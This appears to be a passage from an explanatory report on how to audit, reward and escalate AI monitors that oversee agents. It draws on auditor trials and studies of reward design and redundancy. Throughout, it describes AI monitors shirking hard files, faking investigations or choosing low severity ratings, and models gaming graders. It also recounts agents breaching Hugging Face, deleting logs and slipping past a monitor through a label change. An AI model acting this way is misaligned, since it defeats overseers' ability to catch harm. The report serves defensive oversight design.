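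Audits can also measure how much a monitor misses, but this may take a bigger sample than changing its incentives does. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), if a reviewer misses half of all violations and never raises a false alarm, finding none in about 120 transcripts is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% contain one. By the same arithmetic, ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 6,000 transcripts. A company could therefore audit enough files to change its monitor's incentives and still know little about the monitor's rarest failures.

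### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence for such audits comes from Gujarat, the Indian state whose pollution inspectors concentrated on the dirtiest plants. Gujarat also requires some plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and send pollution readings to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform of this system in a randomised trial with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

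Under the old rules, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors often seem to have made up readings. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while independent checks found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, but the checks found only 19% in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a reading just under the limit than to take a measurement. An AI monitor takes a similar shortcut when it writes "insufficient evidence" without looking for any.

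The reform applied to about half of the plants. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, measured by these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

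False reports that a plant was within the limit fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at plants under the reformed system, so the reform did more than attract honest firms. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, and some false reporting continued.

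Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that they helped, but this compares periods of time rather than randomly chosen groups. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and had benefits of $7,300.

India's national Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) have since made random assignment mandatory for registered environmental auditors, but they leave fees to government guidelines.

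Random assignment and central payment stopped plants from shopping for a lenient auditor. The equivalent for AI monitors is to prevent the team whose agents are under review from choosing the monitor, setting its threshold or scoring it. The equivalent of the higher fee is giving the monitor enough computing time to read a long file properly.

An operator who adapts the back-checks for a monitor has to sample the files the monitor left closed as well as its written findings. The colleges only repeated readings that auditors had submitted, but a monitor chooses which files to open, while the auditors had not chosen which plants to visit. If the operator checked only written findings, the monitor would have more reason to leave hard files closed.

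A second team can also measure the pollution in smoke, so the trial is good evidence that back-checks make overseers report honestly when there is a clear answer. It is weaker evidence that they would do the same for ambiguous transcripts.

### Planting cases with known answers

An operator knows the truth about any case it has invented. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010), an economic theory paper, explains how to base a monitor's pay on such cases when nobody else can see the monitor's work. Suppose Ann owns a restaurant and employs Bob to check each night that the cash in the till matches the bills. Bob has no reason to count the cash if Ann pays him the same whatever he reports, and if she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting.

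Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage. Airport security officials do something similar when they add images of bombs to the X-ray screens that inspectors watch.

Suppose one file in 20 is a planted attack and the rest are harmless. A monitor earns 20 points for flagging an attack and about 1.05 for clearing a harmless file, so it averages one point per file whether it flags everything or clears everything. If it investigates every file and is always right, it averages two points, so investigating is worthwhile as long as the effort is equivalent to losing less than one point per file. In the worked model's hard case, an investigation catches 60% of attacks and clears 80% of harmless files. The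 average is then 1.4 points, so investigating is worthwhile only if the effort is equivalent to losing less than 0.4 points per file.

Under Ann's contract, Bob loses his wage for reporting the truth if a waiter robs the till on a night when she leaves it alone. An operator that treated every unplanted file as harmless would likewise penalize its monitor for finding a real attack. It should score its monitor only on files whose answer the operator knows, meaning planted attacks and files that people have carefully checked and found harmless, and mix them with ordinary traffic so that the monitor can't tell which files count.

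AI companies already plant cases to test their monitors. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review, OpenAI's system for approving agents' actions, on synthetic cases because real traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent would have weakened security, moved data without permission or done something irreversible. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes testing whether the oversight systems that companies use in production catch sabotage, by directing an AI system to sabotage research.

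Planted cases stop working if the monitor recognises them. It could then score well on the test by investigating the planted cases while leaving hard real ones unopened. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's coding monitor achieved a perfect result on a test with planted sabotage, but the company acknowledged that the test was easier than real deployment in several ways. One check is to ask a separate copy of the monitor to sort planted cases from real ones. If it does better than chance, the planted cases need to be more realistic.

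Most planted cases are also too easy. An operator that writes an obvious attack knows the right answer, but the monitor in the worked model would investigate obvious attacks anyway if they were serious enough. Better planted cases would come from real files that looked ambiguous at the time but were later resolved, with names and other details changed.

### Paying for evidence instead of for opening files

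Rewarding a monitor for opening files can produce empty investigations. In the worked model, a bonus of 3.4 points would be just enough to make a real investigation of the hard file better than leaving it closed. But the monitor could also open the file, read nothing and write "insufficient evidence". If that note were no easier to trace than a closed file, the monitor would expect to gain 2.9 points, the bonus minus an expected loss of 0.5. A real investigation would leave it with an expected loss of 0.48, even after the bonus.

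Longer reports don't solve this. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into code and rated AI-written critiques, partly on whether they found the inserted bug and covered every serious issue. A model could usually raise these ratings by writing long critiques that covered many points, so the contractors also rated whether critiques included invented bugs or trivial complaints.

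Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what happens when only some verdicts come with evidence. They trained small language models to review short computer programs. A model could call a program buggy and give an input on which it fails, which a checker could confirm. Or it could call the program correct, which no test can prove. The reward paid an amount *b* for every "correct" verdict, even on a buggy program, and an amount *r* for a confirmed bug. If the model's attempts to prove a bug succeed with chance *p*, reporting the bug pays better on average when

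*p × r > b*

One of the models proved bugs 73.5% of the time before this training, so a confirmed bug had to earn at least 1.36 times the reward for an unproved "correct". Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on two code models, on logic puzzles and on school maths problems where the safe option was "I don't know". The model ended up taking the safe option almost every time in most runs with rewards well below the threshold, but in no run with rewards above it. On the logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still recover the right answer from the model's internal activity after the model had stopped giving it, so the model had not lost the information.

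This is the closest experiment so far to the worked model. It shows that training can teach a reviewer to leave problems alone because the safe verdict earns a higher reward. But the models were small, they reviewed programs rather than agents, and none of the cases were dangerous.

Setting the reward for bugs too high caused the opposite problem. When the expected reward for trying to prove a bug was three times the reward for answering "correct", both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. When it was twice the reward, they recognised correct programs about as often as before training. An operator therefore has to track false alarms as well as misses, as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) does in its tests of AI monitors.

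The same reward may not suit both easy and hard cases. If a monitor can prove only 25% of hard problems, the reward for a confirmed problem has to be more than four times the reward for a clean verdict to make hard cases worth opening. At four times, an easy problem that the monitor can prove 95% of the time has an expected reward 3.8 times that of a clean verdict, which is in the range where the code models made many false accusations. A higher reward for hard files might solve this, provided someone other than the monitor decides which files are hard.

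The order of training matters too. On the harder logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with rewards that made proof worthwhile, which also improved its proofs, and then lowered the rewards. The model still gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time. When they trained the same model with the lower rewards from the start, that rate fell to between 4% and 15%. A developer could begin a monitor's training with problems it can prove and add harder cases as it improves.

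It may also be possible to stop rewarding monitors for clearing an agent without evidence. On the logic puzzles, where a model could prove either answer, rewarding only proved answers kept it at least 90% honest. A monitor can't prove that an agent is innocent, but it can show what it checked. For example, it could get credit for clearing the backup agent only if it listed the files that filled the disk and showed that the entries due for deletion recorded nothing unusual.

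### Credit for "cannot determine"

In some hard cases, the honest answer is "cannot determine" because the evidence doesn't settle the matter. A monitor that gets no credit for this answer has a reason to guess or to avoid investigating the case. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four widely used AI benchmarks also give no credit for declining to answer. But if the credit is easy to earn, a monitor can answer "cannot determine" to avoid work.

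In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a small model for its explanations as well as its answers. Roughly 30% of its training questions lacked the information needed to solve them. On these, the model earned 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly named what was missing. On answerable questions, it earned 1 point for the right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and it lost a point for "I don't know".

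If a model would answer half of the answerable questions correctly and can name the missing information, declining earns it more reward on average than answering once it thinks a question is more than 60% likely to be unanswerable. The threshold is 83% if it can only say "I don't know". The trained model declined unanswerable questions more often than the original model and explained them better, while still doing well on answerable ones.

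A monitor's operator could build such cases by deleting the decisive evidence from a real file. In the backup agent's case, the operator could remove the record of what filled the disk. The monitor would earn full credit only if it reported what it had checked and named the missing record. It would lose points for giving the same answer when the record was in the file.

This works well only if the grader knows the answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), researchers trained models on general-knowledge questions with a credit of 0.85 for "I don't know". In one set of runs, a model graded against an answer key declined 38% of the questions and got 16% wrong. Models graded by two AI judges declined only 17% and 19% and got about twice as many wrong, presumably because the judges rewarded guessing by accepting some wrong answers. In another set, training with one of the judges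 produced as much caution as training with the key. Making a judge stricter reduced wrong answers to 4%, but right answers also fell, from 50% to 33%. These figures come from only one or two runs per setting.

### Findings that people don't want

A monitor's score can also depend on whether people like what it finds. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI code reviewer that OpenAI deliberately set to miss slightly more problems in exchange for fewer false alarms. Their reason is that programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time, and a reviewer that nobody uses catches nothing. In their account, a comment is worth making if

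*P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

is greater than zero. This rule does not neglect dangerous cases as long as the cost saved reflects the full harm. A 10% chance of preventing $2 million in damage is worth $200,000, far more than a programmer's time.

The risk is that an operator rewards a monitor for something easier to measure than the cost saved. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. These are reasonable signs of a useful tool, but a security monitor trained to maximise them would learn to report small bugs with quick fixes and to keep quiet about an ambiguous problem that could delay a launch. The programmers would also be judging the monitor that checks their work, much as plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors.

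OpenAI partly avoids this by separating the reviewer that people use from the checks it uses to train coding models. The training checks can be oversensitive because no programmer has to read every false alarm. A company could similarly separate monitoring, using staff reactions to decide how to present findings and independent audits to score the monitor.

Staff may also need a reason to take unwelcome findings seriously. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors question researchers about work that AI did for them, without letting them use AI to answer. If nobody responsible for the work understands it, the work stops until somebody does. Auditors could also sample closed files and ask the people who run the monitor to explain, without using AI, why each one was safe to leave.

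### Problems that the auditor misses too

The cheapest auditor is another copy of the same monitor that is told to investigate and isn't penalized for mistakes. It can reveal when the monitor is avoiding a problem, but it can't reveal problems that neither copy can detect.

Different models help with this, but only partly. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that 20 readings by models from three families failed to flag 57 of 110 pieces of defective code. Forty readings by six families, some with an extra sentence in the instructions, reduced the number to 32. Some of the gain probably came from rereading alone, since a defect with a 5% chance of being noticed in each reading would be missed by all 20 readings 36% of the time, but by all 40 only 13% of the time. Most of the defects missed at first involved behaviour that the written specification did not settle. More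 auditors may still notice such defects, but the operator could also help by stating more clearly what the code or agent is supposed to do.

A monitor is hardest to score when nobody ever learns the truth. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) describes peer prediction, which rewards a model if its answer helps a second model predict a third model's answer. The idea is that honest, informative answers predict one another better than careless ones. However, monitors that all overlook the same problem may also predict one another's answers very well. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) tested related methods on AI outputs. Given one pair of faithful outputs and one pair that included a problematic output, the methods ranked the pairs correctly 64% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That might be enough to compare two monitors over thousands of files, but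 it is a poor basis for penalizing a monitor's decision on a single file.

Audit records sometimes can't show whether an AI deployment is safe. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) simulated 272 pairs of deployments, one safe and one harmful, with identical audit records. Each of the nine methods that relied on those records made the same decisions about both deployments in every pair. Telling them apart required new data on the harm each deployment caused, and the final test allowed up to 20,000 observations per deployment.

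An operator can preserve evidence that a later audit might need. If the backup agent deletes the only copy of the audit log, an auditor who selects that case a week later may have no way to tell whether the monitor was right not to investigate. The operator could avoid this by copying the log, as it is written, to a server that its agents can't reach.

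## Escalation rules and overlapping mandates

An audit reviews a file days or weeks after the monitor closed it, and by then the harm may have happened. An operator can also set rules for who must act on a doubtful case, how soon they must act, and which monitor is responsible for it. These rules can help with failures that have little to do with the monitor's incentives, such as a case that no monitor received or an alert that staff ignored.

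### Three escalation rules and one request

Suppose the backup agent asks at 2 a.m. for permission to shorten the audit log. A monitor reads the request once and puts the chance that the agent is hiding something at 5%. If the agent is hiding something, the damage will be $2 million. The escalation rule determines what happens next.

| Rule | If the on-call engineer is awake | If nobody answers |
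|---|---|---|
| Escalate when at least 90% confident of harm | The engineer never hears of the request, and the agent shortens the log | The agent shortens the log |
| Escalate unless at least 99% confident of safety | The engineer looks into the request | The agent shortens the log, and the engineer finds the alert at 8 a.m. |
| Escalate unless at least 99% confident of safety, and pause the agent if nobody answers | The engineer looks into the request | The agent stays paused until morning, and the backup fails again |

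Waiting for 90% confidence makes sense only if a false alarm does nine times as much damage as a miss. That ratio might be right for a court deciding whether to imprison someone, but escalating only means that a person takes a look. If another failed backup costs the company $2,000, a needless pause does a thousandth of the damage of a miss, and pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.1%. For the agent that misreported how long a test took, a miss does almost no harm, so even a strong suspicion wouldn't justify waking anyone. The operator should therefore set a lower threshold when the possible harm is more severe.

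The escalation rule also affects how easily a self-protective monitor can avoid investigating a difficult file. If it has to escalate only when confident of harm, it can stop reading early and not escalate, because one look will rarely make it 90% sure of harm. A rule to escalate unless confident of safety sends a file it hasn't investigated to a person. This rule also helps when the monitor lacks ability, as long as it knows that it hasn't understood the file. It doesn't help if the monitor believes the agent's explanation and is confidently wrong. A self-protective monitor could also still avoid investigating by claiming to be sure without looking, or by escalating every file unread.

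The automatic pause covers cases where people don't act. But it protects the audit log only if the system withholds the permission while it waits for an answer. If the monitor reviews actions after the agent has taken them, the log entries will be gone before the pause begins.

### OpenAI's pause rule

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule in August 2026 that comes close to an automatic pause. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor that reads agents' reasoning finds something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August the company was still building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers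 the page.

The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, but it can still leave about an hour between the monitor's finding and the pause. In July, the pause would have come before the breach if OpenAI is right that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day ahead. An hour's delay would be far too long, however, to stop an agent from deleting a log.

It is less clear whether the rule would have stopped the test run in June. Staff could not have shown that the alert of 27 June was a false positive, because they already knew that the agents were using the package service to reach other parts of the network. However, the alert came from a network security tool, and the 30-minute rule covers severe alerts from monitors that read reasoning. OpenAI is also developing severity levels for other security signals, with triggers that include attempts to get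 around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Staff might also call an alert a false positive because they expect hacking in a hacking test, unless the rule defines the term more narrowly.

The rule also depends on the monitor's severity rating. OpenAI's coding monitor gave no real conversation its highest rating in its first five months, so a pause rule tied to that rating would never have taken effect in that time. It would also have missed any dangerous case that the monitor rated as moderate. A monitor could avoid causing a disruptive pause by choosing a lower rating.

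A pause also raises the question of who may end it. OpenAI repaired the package service in early July and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, points out that researchers, security staff and infrastructure operators could each see only part of what the agents were doing. Singh proposes that a safety team should review the findings of research and security staff before work restarts, and be able to withhold approval even if engineers have fixed the broken service. The company would also record its evidence and reasons for restarting. OpenAI says it will clarify who can pause activity and who can approve a restart.

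### What the alerts cost

Escalating every case that might be harmful can produce very many alerts. Suppose a company's agents produce 10 million logs a month, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of the harmful logs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 95 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones. If a person spends 20 minutes on each alert, the company will need more than 200 full-time staff to review them, and about one alert in 1,050 will be real.

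A second stage can investigate these alerts more deeply before anyone sees them. If it also recognises 95% of the real problems and wrongly passes on 1% of the false alarms, about 90 true alerts and 1,000 false ones will reach people. One in 12 of these alerts is now real, and two or three people can handle them all. But the second stage drops about five of the harmful cases that the first one caught.

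These figures are optimistic because the harmless files that reach the second stage are the ones the first stage already flagged as suspicious. If the second stage wrongly passes on 10% of them, people will receive 10,000 false alerts and the company will need about 21 staff. To do better, the second stage probably needs evidence beyond the transcript the first stage used.

The five harmful cases that the second stage rejects are also likely to be hard ones, so the operator should audit a random sample of that stage's rejections.

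With a second stage, the company can also afford to lower the first monitor's threshold. Suppose the first monitor now catches 99 of the 100 harmful logs but flags 5% of the harmless ones. The second stage has to investigate about 500,000 files. With its original error rates, it sends people 94 true alerts and 5,000 false ones, which take about 11 staff to handle. The company catches four more harmful cases a month and pays for eight more people and five times as many investigations. The extra expense is worthwhile if the cases are as serious as an attack on another company, but not if they are as minor as a wasted hour of computing.

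False pauses do more harm when they stop more work. Pausing one agent for an hour after each of 1,000 false alerts would hardly matter to a company with 10 million logs a month, but pausing a whole training run each time would halt research. OpenAI is building tools that can stop work by agent, type of test or workload, which should make staff less reluctant to use them.

### Who hears about an unresolved case

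A prompt alert achieves little if the person who receives it has no power to act. Charnock and colleagues, writing for GovAI in September 2026, compare ways of escalating the findings of outside evaluators who work inside an AI company and have access like an employee's.

| Who receives a serious finding | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company's usual contacts, with no formal procedure | Companies can easily accept it | The finding may never reach senior decision-makers |
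| A named senior employee responsible for safety | One person answers for the response | That person may have reason to play the finding down, or may lack authority |
| The board or another independent oversight body | A second group can require action if managers don't respond | It works only if the body is independent and has clear thresholds |
| A government body | It may have legal powers to investigate and require changes | Companies may be less willing to let evaluators in voluntarily |

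Charnock and colleagues recommend that findings go first to the senior employee, then to the board if they are serious or unresolved, and to a government body only in exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety. They think government reporting may be hard to establish while companies take part voluntarily.

METR's public report on its visit to Anthropic describes no formal procedure for findings that the company declined to fix. Anthropic did fix one bug within 24 hours of hearing about it. The bug had left calls to subagents (agents started by another agent) unmonitored. This shows that a willing company can act quickly without a formal procedure, but one is most needed when the company doesn't want to fix the problem.

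The word "unresolved" matters in the recommendation because a hard case may never look serious enough to escalate on its own. But Charnock and colleagues don't specify what should trigger each step. They also note that evaluators who visit only occasionally may not learn until their next visit that a company has ignored a finding. A deadline would help with both problems. For example, any finding that the senior employee had neither fixed nor rebutted within two weeks could go to the board automatically.

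A company could use the same levels for its AI monitors' alerts. The on-call engineer would still decide on the backup agent's request at 2 a.m., since a board can't meet within 30 minutes. But if engineers approved ten similar requests in a month without finding out why agents wanted to shorten the log, the senior employee should hear about the pattern.

### Cases outside every mandate

Escalation rules don't help if each monitor decides that a case isn't its job. For example, if one monitor looks for stolen data and another for wasted computing power, both might ignore deleted log entries. The operator could add a duty to refer, which would require a monitor that notices something suspicious outside its mandate to send it to another monitor or a person rather than close the case.

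A referral can fail if nobody checks what happened to it, as when the US Food and Drug Administration left oversight of the New England Compounding Center to Massachusetts. Under a better rule, the first monitor would keep the case until another accepts it. If none accepts within a set time, such as an hour, the case would go to a person. The operator should also count referrals, because a self-protective monitor could refer hard cases that fall within its own mandate.

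Some evidence suggests that a duty to refer problems isn't enough. In the sepsis experiment, requiring every coder to escalate concerns to the manager did not reliably close the safety gap between teams and single agents. A monitor also has to notice a problem before it can refer it, and a monitor that looks only for stolen data may pay little attention to anything else.

Another remedy is to assign one monitor whatever no other monitor covers. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw that METR found at Anthropic, which this remedy would have helped with. One of the company's monitors read only traffic labeled as coming from its coding tool, Claude Code. Changing a single setting changed the label on an agent's traffic, so the monitor no longer received it. A catch-all monitor would receive everything that the others had not recorded as read, whatever its label. The operator could check it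 by comparing the number of logs that agents produced with the number that monitors read, and by planting test transcripts with missing or false labels.

A catch-all mandate is harder to define for types of harm. An instruction to look for "anything else that matters" gives the monitor little guidance, and an operator can't easily test it on harms that nobody has thought of. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole's argument about unclear missions applies here, because the operator will struggle to tell a good catch-all monitor from a poor one. The catch-all may still be worth having, since without it nobody would look for those harms.

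### Deliberate overlap

An operator can also give two monitors the same cases on purpose. The political scientist Martin Landau defended this kind of duplication in government, which reformers tended to see as waste, in his 1969 essay *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. In passages quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), he argued that an organisation can be more reliable than any of its parts if some of them duplicate others. Each duplicate adds the same amount to the cost but divides the chance of failure again.

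Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of harmful cases, and their misses are unrelated. If either can escalate a case, they will both miss only one harmful case in 400. But their false alarms add up, so the 100,000 in the earlier example become almost 200,000. In a two-stage system, both monitors have to agree before a person sees the case, so there are few false alarms but more misses. An operator could let either monitor escalate the most dangerous kinds of case and require agreement for the rest.

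Landau also valued overlap because it helps reveal mistakes. In a system with only the minimum number of parts, he wrote, "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). An operator with one monitor has nothing to compare that monitor's closed files with. If a second monitor opens a file that the first left closed, their disagreement gives the operator a reason to look.

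*The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) recommends adding duplicates where a failure would be most destructive, as designers did when they gave the Boeing 747 three inertial navigation systems. Governments often duplicate work less carefully. More than a dozen American federal agencies share responsibility for food safety, and Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, attributes much of this kind of overlap to the way Congress divides its committees. Unplanned overlap may leave dangerous cases without a backup even when it covers easy ones several times.

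Landau's arithmetic works only if the monitors fail independently. Suppose both are copies of one model that misses five cases in a hundred, and four of those misses come from a blind spot the copies share. The second copy can then catch at most one of the five.

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains the three mechanisms behind this warning. The first is a common-mode error, in which one failure brings down everything. A third engine protects an aircraft if another engine stops, but it can also catch fire. Similarly, each new guard might be working for the terrorists. Second, guards may shirk because they expect colleagues to do the work. Third, managers who feel safer may take bigger risks.

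All three could affect AI monitors. Each added monitor is another system that has access to sensitive logs and that an agent might try to manipulate. Monitors might leave hard files to each other, as models did in some bystander experiments. A company with five monitors might give its agents permissions that it would not have given them with only one.

How much this matters depends on how far each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness, which nobody knew. Bunn (2004) examined the model of shirking in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan. In the model, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Five guards together are only 56% effective, which is worse than one, and six are useless. If each additional guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level,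 five guards are about 92% effective. With a reduction of 5%, they are about 99% effective. Sagan did not advise against more guards, and Bunn wanted tests with mock attackers to find out what happens in practice.

An AI company can run such tests far more cheaply. It could send the same 1,000 planted attacks past one monitor, then two, then five, and see whether each monitor investigates less as the number grows. It could also avoid telling the monitors about each other, which is hardly possible with guards who share a gatehouse. This should keep a monitor from leaving work to others it knows about, but would not undo a habit it learned in training because it shared a score with other monitors. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, makes a related criticism of earlier work on overlapping agencies, which treated the agencies' behaviour as fixed and so ignored how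 they might respond to each other.

### Leaving one party responsible

Overlap can also make it unclear who should have acted. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, treat this mathematically, counting a party as responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffuse if more than one party is responsible for the same outcome, and there is a responsibility gap if no party is.

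Suppose two monitors read the audit-log request and either can escalate it. If neither does, responsibility is diffuse, because each could have prevented that outcome. In a two-stage system, the request reaches a person only if the first monitor flags it and the second confirms the flag. If the first does not flag it, nobody is responsible under this definition. The first monitor could not have guaranteed that the request would reach a person, because the second might have rejected the flag, and the second never received the request. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes the same gap in many American states, where a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it.

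Naumov and Tao prove that two parties making a decision can avoid diffusion only by letting one of them decide alone. With three or more, any arrangement that avoids diffusion must at some point give the whole decision to a single party, although the others may choose which one. Naumov and Tao call such an arrangement an elected dictatorship. A companion paper, *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), proves that an arrangement has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

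For AI monitors, this could mean a dispatcher that reads each request and assigns it to one monitor, which alone decides whether to escalate. If the audit-log case goes wrong, the operator knows which monitor did not escalate it.

The proofs assume that the parties act in turn and that each knows everything the earlier ones did, which is often not true of real monitors. A single responsible monitor can also be wrong, with no second monitor to catch the mistake. As one compromise, an operator can let several monitors read each file and report what they notice to one monitor, which can open any file and has to make the decision. The extra readers give the deciding monitor more chances to learn of a problem, and it can't blame them for a file it chose to leave closed. In the sepsis experiment, putting one agent in charge of the whole program's safety worked better than any other single change.

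### Reasons for closing a case

An operator who has made one monitor responsible still has to judge its decisions, even when the files are too technical for most staff to follow. Courts face a similar difficulty with government agencies. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from American administrative law, the rules Congress and the courts use to control agencies that know more than lawmakers and judges do and may not share their aims.

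One lesson is to delegate power for limited purposes, with clear guidance, and to not delegate some decisions at all. A company could let its monitor close cases about wasted computing time but require a person's approval to close any case in which an agent might destroy records. The monitor then couldn't drop the audit-log request on its own.

Another lesson is that a court can check how an agency reached a decision even if it can't judge whether the decision was right. The agency has to consider the whole record of evidence and give its true reasons, not a justification it thought of afterwards. Caputo suggests asking the same of AI systems that make governance decisions.

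In monitoring, this would require a monitor to record why it is closing a case when it closes it. The record should name the evidence the monitor read, including any that pointed to harm. Written reasons let supervisors check why a case was closed, but they make closing a hard case riskier for the monitor only if somebody checks them, for example in random audits.

An operator can test whether a monitor's stated reason actually led to its decision. Suppose the monitor closes the audit-log case because the disk was nearly full. The operator edits the file to say the disk is half empty and gives it to a fresh copy of the monitor. If the copy also closes the case but cites another reason, the full disk probably didn't decide the first case. Courts can't rerun an agency's decision this way. Caputo also expects that reading a model's chain of thought or studying its internal workings could reveal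 more about its reasons than people can learn about a human agency's. But written reasoning alone may omit the real reason. In the experiments on o3, the model sometimes acted to satisfy its grader without mentioning it.

The legal comparison is weakest for decisions not to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. An operator who copied American law closely would therefore require monitors to give careful reasons for investigating but much less justification for closing a file, which would make avoidance easier. Caputo presents the lessons as preliminary and acknowledges that administrative law is a poor fit for many problems in AI governance.

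### Access to dangerous material

None of these rules helps if the monitor's safety rules make it refuse to read the file. The first remedy is to treat a refusal as an unresolved case. If a monitor must escalate any file it isn't confident is safe, a refused file would go automatically to another monitor with permission to read it, and then to a person if the second monitor also failed.

An operator could use a model without the usual restrictions to read refused files. AI companies already have such models. Charnock and colleagues note that companies have given them to some outside evaluators to test what the models can do. Alternatively, the operator could remove the dangerous parts of a file and let an ordinary monitor read the rest, but this may also remove the evidence. If an agent hid an instruction to delete the audit log inside a piece of attack code, a monitor that saw only "code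 removed" would miss it.

A model without restrictions is a risk, because someone could misuse it or a malicious log could contain instructions meant to hijack it. Charnock and colleagues recommend safeguards for human evaluators that would also suit this monitor, such as limiting its access to the material it needs, recording everything it does, and keeping the ability to revoke that access. The operator should also keep it from running code or using the internet, because it needs only to read the attack logs and write a report. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, had plenty of tools and fewer safeguards than usual.
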